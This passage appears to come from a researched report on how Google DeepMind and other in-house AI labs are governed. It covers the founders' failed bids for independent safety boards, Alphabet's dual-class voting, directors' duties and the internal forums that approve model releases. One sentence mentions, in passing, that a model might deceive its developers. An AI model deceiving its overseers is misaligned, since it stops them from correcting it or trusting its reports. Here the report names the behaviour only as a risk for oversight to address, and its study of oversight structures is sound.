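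Alphabet's shares still fell almost 13% in a day, the worst one-day fall in its history, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Search had grown by 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, and analysts had expected 15% in the third. Many feared that AI was taking business from search. The lab therefore has to improve Google's products without destroying the advertising that pays for it. Hassabis acknowledged this problem in February 2026, saying, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

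Amazon has less existing business to protect, and AI gives it more to sell. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary cloud services, such as storage. Amazon also earns money when customers run other companies' models on its machines, which helps explain how it could cut back its own Nova models so drastically. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI's models, though it wants to depend on them less.

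Meta wants a model for its own apps. Muse Spark can link to public Instagram, Facebook and Threads posts when it answers a question, and Meta plans to add photos and videos from those apps to its answers, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta told investors in October that Muse takes a lot of computing power to run. It expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would allow Muse to turn a profit once its revenue grew. In March 2026, Meta also set up a second AI engineering group, under its chief technology officer, alongside Wang's lab. Many observers saw this as Zuckerberg's hedge in case Wang's team spent too much time on superintelligence and too little on products.

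### The alarm over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It answered questions directly, while Google's search page offered a list of links with advertisements beside them. Three weeks later, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai moved teams from several departments onto new AI prototypes and products, many of them meant to be ready for a conference in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. Pichai later said the phrase had come from someone else, but did not deny that it was used.

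Fortune (2023) reported in April that Samsung might replace Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones. The contract was worth about $3 billion a year to Google, nearly twice DeepMind's combined losses for 2017 to 2019.

That month Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind. Hassabis has since said that a practical reason for the merger was that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects. The merged lab concentrated on Gemini. He told Fortune that the aim had been to bring back the "shipping culture" of Google's earlier years, which meant taking "calculated risks" and releasing products quickly, while staying rigorous about what to release.

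The turn worked by its own commercial standards. Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025, and Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI declared its own code red in December. Alphabet's shares rose about 65% that year. Search, the business Google had feared for, was still growing in 2026.

### Fewer papers and closed weights

OpenAI had built ChatGPT on Google's published transformer design, and DeepMind became more careful about publishing such work. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced stricter checks on research papers.

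DeepMind had begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members to let them publish a paper. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted a current researcher from a newspaper report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." A former researcher said that the company now "cares more about product", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

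A company that spends this much on research has an ordinary reason not to give competitors the results within weeks, and a delay can also slow the spread of methods that somebody might misuse. Another complaint in the same report is more worrying for safety. Researchers said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models in a poor light and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. People outside these companies cannot inspect the models properly, so they depend on such papers to learn what goes wrong with them. The evidence is limited because all of these accounts rest on one newspaper's unnamed sources.

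Meta made a similar change a year later. It had given away its Llama models, but in April 2026 it initially offered Muse Spark only through its own app and website and in a private trial for selected partners. Kahn judged this more closed than the approach of Meta's rivals, whose models outside developers could pay to use. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include new open models.

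Giving Llama away pleased programmers and lost Meta few sales, because Meta sold advertising and hardly sold models at all. Judging by the timing, this became harder to justify once Meta was paying hundreds of millions for individual researchers and wanted Muse to earn money of its own. Llama 4's poor reception may have mattered as much, since Meta was rebuilding its models from scratch and had less of a following among programmers left to please.

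### The difficult summer of 2026

Google's lead after Gemini 3 did not last. In May 2026 Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its yearly developer conference and promised to release it in June. By August it had missed three release dates for the model, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google had released three smaller Flash models in the meantime. The best of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

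Nolan spoke to three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. The engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. One said "they dropped the ball a little bit" in the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were building coding agents, and the same technology also proved useful for office work.

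If that account is right, the parent's main business set a deadline and also influenced which abilities the lab worked on, and the choice of abilities was poor even commercially. Anthropic had no search engine to defend and could put its effort into coding.

The engineer also described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had returned to work on Gemini, had told staff in a February 2025 memo that 60 hours was the "sweet spot" of productivity.

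Some of the best-known researchers left. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini and co-invented the transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic too. Jeff Dean left in August, on the day Google announced a new head for the lab. Employees gave Nolan several reasons, including frustration at being behind and the hope of getting shares in a rival before it went public. Google had paid some staff large bonuses to stay, but a company already worth trillions cannot easily offer the same chance of sudden wealth.

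Google disputed parts of this account. A spokesperson said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing, that people moved between technology companies all the time, and that Google continued to attract researchers who shared DeepMind's mission. Google also pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. Four anonymous people cannot speak for a lab of thousands, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the missed dates were public, and Google conceded that it had to improve at agents and, as its critics said, at coding.

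Google recovered quickly. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of its index, though only selected users could try it (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). As a coding agent, it did about as well as Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost per task.

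Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's new head, credited AI systems that help build their successors, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). The change of leadership was almost certainly not the only cause, because Google had said before August that it was already training Gemini 4.

### Does a rich parent buy patience?

Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (March 2026) argued that Google's cash had freed DeepMind's scientists to do basic research without worrying much about revenue. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year and had begun testing advertisements. When asked whether he felt the same pressure to make money, Hassabis said that his lab felt no need for "knee-jerk decisions".

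DeepMind's accounts show that it lost about £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019, while it was working on protein structures with no product in sight. Google let the work continue and waived DeepMind's debt. AlphaFold 2, which came out of this work, has since helped more than two million researchers in 190 countries. Few investors would have funded it. Still, Hassabis himself had not been sure that he wanted Google's money on Google's terms, since the founders spent three years trying to regain some independence.

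Google could be patient because the sums were small for it and the research did not affect its main business. Once ChatGPT threatened Search, Google gave its lab more money than ever but less time to produce results. Other parents have been less patient from the start. Amazon closed its AGI Lab before it was two years old, and Meta replaced much of its AI leadership after one disappointing model.

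A rich parent does seem to give its lab the chance to survive a failure. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is almost a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it because of its chips, cloud business and products. Google went through the summer without a leading model and was back near the top by November. An independent lab that missed as many deadlines might have lost its customers, and then its investors.

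That ought to make it easier for Google to hold a model back when safety tests go badly. But the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro is poor evidence that it would, because the engineers who talked about the delay blamed weak coding, and people in the lab were working 60-hour weeks to end it.

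## Could DeepMind's founders bind Google to safety terms?

DeepMind's founders did not want safety decisions to depend on Google's goodwill. They asked for limits on Google's control before selling it the company in 2014, and talks about stronger limits continued until 2021. Their failed attempt is the longest known effort to put an in-house lab under independent oversight.

Much of the story comes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to tianpan.co's 2026 review of the book. Few writers have had that much access to him, but much of the story therefore depends on one negotiator's memory of events.

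### The terms of the sale

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. DeepMind still had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a business plan in which games would pay for research, so the founders could set conditions. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, reported that they wanted Google's money and computing power without losing control. DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately from Google.

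Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, quotes Hassabis's description of one condition in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026): "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." Read literally, the condition rules out weapons, surveillance by intelligence agencies, and even scheduling repairs for an air force.

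In 2014 it was easy to tell which technology came from DeepMind, but it has been much harder since the lab merged with Google Brain in 2023, because Gemini draws on the work of both. A lawyer for Google could argue that the old condition never covered Gemini. Whatever its legal force, the condition did not stop Google from signing a contract with the Pentagon in 2026.

The founders also obtained an ethics board. Google and DeepMind both declined to name its members, and for years outsiders knew little beyond the fact that it existed. Hodson then reported that the two companies had signed a contract before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control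 of its most dangerous work. Another source said that all three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

If Hodson's sources were right, this was a remarkable thing for a buyer to sign. It had at least two weaknesses, however.

The board's control depended on the arrival of AGI, for which there is no agreed test. Google could sell a series of general models, each slightly more capable than the last, and say each time that the model was not yet the AGI the contract meant. If the founders disagreed, someone would have to settle the dispute, probably in private.

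Once Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, it could replace DeepMind's directors under ordinary British company law, unless the parties had agreed otherwise. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties to the contract, Google could then in effect change it alone. The founders would have been better protected if they had also signed in their own names, or if an outside body had the right to sue. Neither company has said whether anyone had such a right.

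No public authority could fill the gap, because none had reviewed the deal. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?* points out that competition regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain did not intervene in the purchase. DeepMind had very little revenue, which is often a criterion for deciding which mergers to review. A competition regulator would probably have focused more on markets than on AGI, but a review might at least have made some of the terms public.

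### One meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and had warned loudly about the dangers of AI. According to Mallaby, this was the board's only meeting. Four months later Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

A safety board needs to know what the lab is building and how far it has got, which a competitor would also like to know. A company can ask board members to declare their interests and stay out of rival projects. But in 2015 few people both took AGI seriously and had enough standing to argue with Google, and several of them were investors or about to start projects of their own. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would have excluded many of the people the founders might have wanted.

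Hodson's account is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's. In 2019, Hodson's sources described an Ethics Board with real legal power, but the safety board had held its only meeting four years earlier. The two may have been legally separate bodies, or a single body may have kept its formal powers but never used them. A board whose authority begins with AGI has no regular business until then, so it can lapse without anyone abolishing it.

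### Project Mario

The founders then sought a stronger arrangement in a campaign code-named Project Mario. Mallaby describes several versions of it.

One proposal was a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either side would have needed two of the independents for a majority, so neither could have imposed a decision alone. Much would have depended on who could appoint and remove the independents. It would also have mattered whether Alphabet kept its rights as owner, because if it could dismiss the directors, it wouldn't have needed to win their votes.

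Alphabet would have paid all of DeepMind's costs but held only a third of the votes. It had little reason to accept that arrangement unless the founders could threaten it with something worse.

DeepMind's founders did prepare a threat to leave Google with $5 billion of outside money. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of it. Judging by its accounts, DeepMind's costs were roughly £570 million in 2018, or about $700 million at the exchange rate then, so $5 billion would have covered about seven years at that level. But costs were growing quickly, reaching around £740 million in 2019, and a lab outside Google would also have had to find other computers.

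The larger difficulty was that the founders no longer owned DeepMind. They could resign and hope that their researchers would follow, but the code, the patents and the name belonged to a Google subsidiary, and only Google could sell them. The plan therefore depended on employees' willingness to leave, which gave the founders strong leverage. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and the mission than to the parent company. Google would rather have had them in London than at Facebook or Apple. The founders never carried out the plan.

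In another version, the founders wanted to make DeepMind a "global interest company", using a British legal form called a company limited by guarantee, which charities and clubs often use. Such a company has no shares, so it has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. The members normally appoint the directors, and the company's constitution can state its purpose and forbid it to pay out profits.

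A company without shares would have addressed the root problem with the 2014 terms, because Google would have had no shares to vote against the safety rules and no later buyer could have acquired the company by paying its owners. According to people familiar with the plans, the founders argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as what they were developing. But the members of such a company can also misuse their power and can be hard to remove, and a constitution that commits them to serving the whole world leaves them plenty of room to decide what the world's interest is.

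By 2018 the plan had reached a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contracts. It provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, about twice what DeepMind was then spending. Term sheets usually don't bind the parties to complete a deal, and Google eventually withdrew.

Even if Google had signed, the money might not have lasted. The ten years would have run until about 2028, and Google's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three times the whole sum. Only part of that spending went on training models, but an independent DeepMind would almost certainly have needed more than the term sheet offered to stay at the frontier. It would probably have had to ask Google for the extra money, and Google could then have asked for some of its control back.

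Talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. Sundar Pichai refused because AI was central to Google's products. Google also told the founders that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab. Pichai's reason is hard to answer from Google's point of view, because if a separate board controlled the technology inside Search, Google would need that board's consent to run its main business. The founders had also spent years telling people that AGI would be the most important technology ever made, and believing this would make Google's management less willing to give up control of it.

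The founders' position had also weakened during the talks. Hodson named Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran Alphabet, as Hassabis's sympathiser at the top, but Page handed control of the company to Pichai in December 2019. Suleyman left DeepMind for a post at Google around the same time. One of Hodson's sources said Alphabet had delayed by two years the founders' earn-outs, the part of their payment for the sale that they would receive only if they stayed. The lab also still depended on Google's money. Hassabis could have resigned, but that would have been an enormous step for someone who mainly wanted to get on with the research.

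### Two panels that Google closed

During these private talks, Google and DeepMind each set up a public panel of outsiders. Both panels were much weaker than the boards the founders wanted, and neither survived its first serious conflict with the company's plans.

DeepMind Health began in February 2016 under Suleyman. Its main product, an app called Streams, warned hospital staff when a patient was getting worse. Because the work needed sensitive medical records, Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of unpaid experts in health care and technology. The panel, chaired by former member of parliament Julian Huppert, published yearly reports. In 2017, Britain's information commissioner found that one of the partner hospitals, the Royal Free in London, had broken the law in how it handled patient data.

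In its June 2018 report, the panel raised almost the same question as Project Mario. It asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. Five months later Google announced its own health division, Google Health, and then said that the Streams team would join it. DeepMind said the panel had been designed for a British organisation and was unlikely to suit a global one.

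The panel's members knew the National Health Service, but they would have been an odd choice to oversee projects in, say, India or the United States. The hospitals also kept legal control of their records, and the information commissioner could still investigate. But Google could have left the panel in place for the British hospitals until it had a replacement. Patients had repeatedly been assured that their records were kept at a distance from Google, and the panel lost its role just as that distance disappeared. Privacy campaigners who had doubted the assurances from the start had good reason to repeat their doubts.

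Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted an even shorter time. Google announced it on 26 March 2019, with eight members who would meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

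The argument for closing the council is that its advice would have had little influence, because many of the staff who would have to act on it no longer respected the members. Removing James alone might have looked like a political purge and started a second dispute, and some people thought that a council on technology used by the whole public should include conservatives. The argument against closing it is that Google had chosen the members itself and could have started again with a better procedure, such as letting several outside bodies nominate people. Google said it would look for other ways to get outside opinions. The council could only give advice, so closing it removed no real check on Google, but it showed how easily the company could get rid of such a body.

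### The case for a seat at the table

Hassabis told Mallaby, in remarks quoted by Turner, that he had at first wanted "to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through arrangements that would work even if the people involved could not rely on one another. He later decided to put his energy "into creating real trust", because he wanted to help decide safety issues when they came up.

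Spelled out, the argument seems to need these premises:

1. Google will not give up control of technology on which its products depend, so further negotiation over independence is wasted effort.
2. Nobody can write rules in advance that will fit the safety problems of much more capable systems.
3. Those problems will arise as particular decisions, which a few senior people at Google will make.
4. Someone who understands the technology, and whom the others trust, can change those decisions.

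So a person who cares about safety should try to become that trusted colleague. Hassabis did this successfully for several years. When he announced the merger with Google Brain in 2023, he told staff that he had built "a fantastic partnership" with Pichai and two other senior colleagues. He became head of the combined lab.

That promotion is probably the best evidence for his view. If DeepMind had become independent in 2018, its safety board would have governed only DeepMind's models, and Google Brain would presumably have built Google's general models without the founders' restrictions. By staying, Hassabis got a say over both labs' models.

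The failure of Project Mario supports the claim that Google would not give up control. It is weaker evidence on whether independent boards protect safety, because none of the proposed boards ever operated. Google's refusal suggests that the boards would have had some power over management, which would otherwise have had little reason to resist them. OpenAI's non-profit board is a better test, but the result was discouraging. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days.

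Hassabis has a stronger case against writing rules too early. The negotiators of 2013 tied their agreement to AGI, and DeepMind's parent then built and sold general models for years while no one could say whether the agreement applied. Rohin Shah, who leads the lab's work on AGI safety and alignment, has similar doubts about fixed promises. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the safety community should stop chasing commitments and build up oversight by experts. But oversight by experts is also a structure. A nine-member board could have reviewed each new model and voted on it, without needing a rule for every one in advance. The problems with rigid rules therefore support choosing a flexible structure much more than they support having none.

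The influence of a trusted insider is the hardest part to judge, because the public would probably never hear of it if Hassabis persuaded Pichai to postpone something dangerous. Hassabis turned down a joint venture with OpenAI around 2019 and gave little priority to a DeepMind project on financial trading, which later ended, according to people familiar with the two episodes. So he could say no to projects that might have made money, but Google did not badly need either one, and a safety decision matters most when the company badly wants to go ahead.

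Turner chose the Pentagon contract as the test because Hassabis had the seat and had once obtained a written promise on this subject. He says the contract gave the employees who objected no binding concession, and asks when the seat would produce one if it did not then. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. This is a single case, and Turner was on the losing side, but defenders of the seat would need to name a case where it worked, and they have not yet named a comparable one.

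### Trust as a form of government

Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, answered Hassabis in *Trust is not Governance* (2026), an essay that United Tech and Allied Workers, a British union branch for technology workers, published on its website. His main objection is that Hassabis's trust in Pichai, even if deserved, does not settle who may inspect a decision, who may block it or who can remove the people who made it. Governance has to settle these questions because a belief about what somebody will do can turn out to be wrong.

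Google can also take away any influence it gives DeepMind's founders. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind in August 2026, and three of the lab's engineers told Fortune that the lab was losing some of its independence. Even if Hassabis keeps all his influence, Pichai's trust in him will not automatically extend to his successor, whereas an independent board could have remained in place after both men left.

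Outsiders also have no way to check whether a company has kept to a private understanding between two executives, as a hospital, a government or a member of the public could with a published contract. Project Mario might have had the same problem, since the founders negotiated all of it in secret and the public learned about the proposals only afterwards. If the founders had announced the 2018 terms, Google would have found it more embarrassing to drop them, but it might also have ended the talks at once.

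Kirsch's remedy is a union. DeepMind's London staff voted to seek one in May 2026, and an employee told Fortune that it might help the leadership "grow a spine" in defending the company's stated values. An election is now due, and if more people vote yes than no, the union will negotiate for about 1,200 employees, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Its supporters want an agreement that lets staff refuse work for ethical reasons, for example on systems that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people.

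A union would draw on the same leverage that made the founders' threat to leave credible, because Google could not easily replace the researchers. In Project Mario that leverage depended on Hassabis's willingness to use it, but a union could act without him or against him. Its power would be limited, because many of the people who work on Gemini are in California, outside the group that is voting, and a right to refuse work would not give members the right to stop a release. Members may also care more about military customers than about whether a model can deceive its developers, and they will disagree on many technical questions.

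Hassabis has not given up on structures altogether. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes his 2026 call for a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government, similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. It would govern every company that produces a frontier model, so it could apply the same rules to Google's competitors, which no agreement between DeepMind and Google could have done. Pichai would then not have to accept a restriction that rival companies escaped. But the body would need political support, which the founders never had to seek in their private talks with Google.

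## Who decides inside the parent company now?

After the founders' talks with Google failed, DeepMind stayed under Google's ordinary chain of command. Alphabet's shareholders elect its directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Pichai chooses who runs the lab. A review forum inside the lab approves each new model. The people at each level can replace those below them, so the largest shareholders have power even over decisions they never hear about.

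### Who holds the votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, can together outvote all the other shareholders. Under Alphabet's dual-class share structure, each Class A share has one vote, each Class B share has ten and Class C shares have none. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Page held 27.4% of the votes in April 2026 and Brin held 25.3%. Together they held 52.7% of the votes, although they own only about 6% of all the shares.

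Class B shares normally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them, so nobody can buy the founders' control on the stock market. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, which it can issue without weakening that control. But neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide the vote.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, can outvote all its other shareholders combined. He controlled about 61% of the votes at the company's 2026 annual meeting, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), an article by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. At Microsoft and Amazon, every share carries one vote and nobody comes close to a majority. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has less than a tenth of its votes. Investors could replace the directors of either company, but large investment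 funds hold many of the shares and rarely oppose the board of a profitable business.

A controlling stake also makes shareholder votes hard to interpret, because the total can hide how much support a proposal had among outside shareholders. Suppose insiders hold 51% of the votes and all oppose a proposal, which gets 20% of the total. Outside shareholders hold the other 49%, so about 41% of their votes (20 ÷ 49) were in favour. Even if all of them had supported the proposal, it would have failed with 49%.

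### How shareholders voted on AI

For Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other investors asked the company to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, including risks to human rights. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025. They also pointed out that Microsoft and several other companies had assigned AI to a board committee.

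The board recommended voting against the proposal, saying that all the directors already discussed AI regularly and that a new Risk and Compliance Committee dealt with AI risks "as needed". The proposal got 3.73% of the vote.

Alphabet does not publish voting results by share class. The last column of this table comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which subtracts the Class B votes, assuming that all of them were cast against the shareholders' proposals.

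| Proposal to Alphabet | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without Class B (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 30.63% | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.31% | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Audit committee to oversee AI | – | 3.73% | 11.5% |

The proposal for equal votes, for example, got 3,847 million of the 12,370 million votes cast. If all 8,358 million Class B votes were cast against it, 95.9% of the remaining 4,012 million were in favour. This is the highest possible figure, because outside support would be lower if any Class B holders abstained or voted in favour. If we exclude only Page's and Brin's votes, support was still about 79%. Outside investors wanted to end the founders' control, and the founders' votes prevented it.

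Fewer than one in eight votes from outside shareholders supported the proposal to have the audit committee oversee AI, so it would have failed even if every share had carried one vote. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem, and that some may think audit committees already have too much to do. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says the proposal prompted the new risk committee. That seems unlikely, since objections to that committee's written duties appear in the proposal.

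Results at other companies were similar. At Meta, a proposal for a report on the data used for AI got 9.9% in 2025 and 10.2% in 2026, and a proposal for equal votes got 26.5%. The attendance figures in Meta (2026) imply that outside support in 2026 was roughly 30% for the first and 78% for the second, assuming again that every Class B share opposed both. Amazon has no controlling founder, yet a proposal there for an AI advisory council focused on workers got 0.001%.

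Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These averages are a poor measure of how much investors worry about dangerous models, because the topics changed from year to year and some proposals were mainly about the water or energy that data centres use. The proposals are usually only requests, which a board can decline even if a majority votes in favour.

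Founder control could also help safety. Shareholders upset by a late model cannot outvote Page and Brin, so the two could support a long delay that Microsoft's directors would have to defend to impatient investors. But at a staff meeting in April 2026, Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, according to one person interviewed for Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Brin does not run the lab, but few managers would ignore such a request from a founder with a quarter of the votes.

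### What directors owe, and to whom

Alphabet is a Delaware corporation. Its directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests before their own. They must also make an honest attempt to monitor serious risks. They owe no comparable duty to the public. Alphabet looks for directors who can represent "the balanced, best interests of our shareholders as a whole".

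If directors held back a model because they feared an accident would bring lawsuits, stricter laws and lost customers, an American court would almost certainly accept their judgement. It would probably also accept the judgement of directors who studied the same risks and honestly decided to release the model.

The difficult cases are those where most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a release would earn Google $1 billion but carried a 1% risk of a disaster costing $500 billion, of which Google would pay $20 billion. Google's expected loss is $200 million, so the release looks profitable. The total expected loss is $5 billion, five times what Google would earn. The directors might still refuse, out of conscience or concern for the company's reputation, but their duty to shareholders gives them little reason to count the other $480 billion.

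A wholly owned lab has no separate public purpose in law unless its constitution states one. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company, has its own directors. British law requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, here its owner, while taking account of employees, the community and the company's reputation. Google DeepMind as a whole is a division of Google, so its head is an employee who takes instructions from Pichai.

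In August 2026 the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told staff in a memo that "our mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change", according to Axios. The memo gives nobody a legal right to hold Google to that mission, though Kavukcuoglu may well mean what he said.

American companies can become public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated benefit to the public. Anthropic is one, and so is Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop. Dean said that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

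### Who approves a model

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its yearly account of responsible AI, describes the company's review bodies in a single paragraph. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Products built on a model then go through separate checks, including central reviews by risk experts and forums for particular kinds of application. A model can therefore pass the first review while a feature based on it, such as an assistant that makes purchases, fails a later one.

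The AGI Futures Council sits above these bodies and consists only of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It discusses the long-term risks and benefits of AGI, including technical safety, and makes recommendations to the board and management. It has no stated power to stop a release. The nine-member board that DeepMind's founders once wanted, by contrast, would have included independent members with votes.

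Google has not made public who belongs to the Launch Review forum or how it reaches a decision. Any safety researcher on it could stop a model if the forum needs everyone's agreement, but could only object if the chair decides after hearing the others. Google also has not said whether Kavukcuoglu or Pichai can overrule the forum, or how often it has turned a model down. Under Google's frontier safety framework, its published rules on severe risks, some decisions go to additional internal bodies, whose members are also Google employees.

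Internal reviewers have stopped releases before. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a team called RESIN, which checked projects against Google's AI principles, blocked AI image generators and voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes. Most teams did not have to consult RESIN, though every project needed a privacy review. In 2022 Google moved RESIN into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. Google said the move would make governance more centralised, but some members worried about how it would affect their work.

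The RESIN case is good evidence that employees can say no when their managers let them. It is weaker evidence about Gemini, because those refusals came before ChatGPT, when Google was under much less pressure to release such products. The forum that approves models is now part of the lab that has to deliver them on time.

### From Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu

For years, Alphabet listed DeepMind under "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate effect on the main business. At the start of 2023, it began counting DeepMind among its corporate costs because other parts of the company were already using the lab's technology, Fortune (2023) reported. Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain that April.

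Brain had belonged to Google Research, a separate division. Pichai put it under Hassabis, who became chief executive of the combined lab. Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai, while the rest of Google Research reported to James Manyika. In *Google DeepMind*, which he published with Hassabis, Pichai promised faster progress and systems that would power the next generation of Google's products. The merger made Hassabis responsible for models that Google's main business would depend on.

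A year later Pichai moved the remaining teams that built models from Google Research into DeepMind. He moved Google Research's responsible-AI teams there too, telling employees in *Building for our AI future* (April 2024) that this was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety group. From then on, DeepMind built Google's main models and employed many of the people who studied their risks.

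On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, who joined DeepMind in its early days and had been its chief technology officer, became senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers.

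A company's chair normally leads its board of directors, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a board for the lab when they announced the change. Hassabis wrote that he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu. That might still give him a great deal of influence, but judging by the two messages, he no longer has the power to order a delay and can only recommend one.

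Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said the change only made official what had already happened, because Hassabis had long been acting as an AI statesman while Kavukcuoglu ran the research (赵, *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*). Hassabis also told staff that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu "for a while". If they are right, little changed in practice in August. But until then Hassabis could have intervened whenever a decision worried him, and now he would need Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to agree.

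Some leaders of Google Cloud thought Kavukcuoglu's appointment would help turn research into products, according to a Reuters report cited in Jungco's *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*. Kavukcuoglu took the job when the flagship model was months late. His stated priority was finishing Gemini, and he told staff that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". He may still be as careful about safety as Hassabis was, and there is no public evidence that he has overridden a warning.

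### The responsibility team moves out

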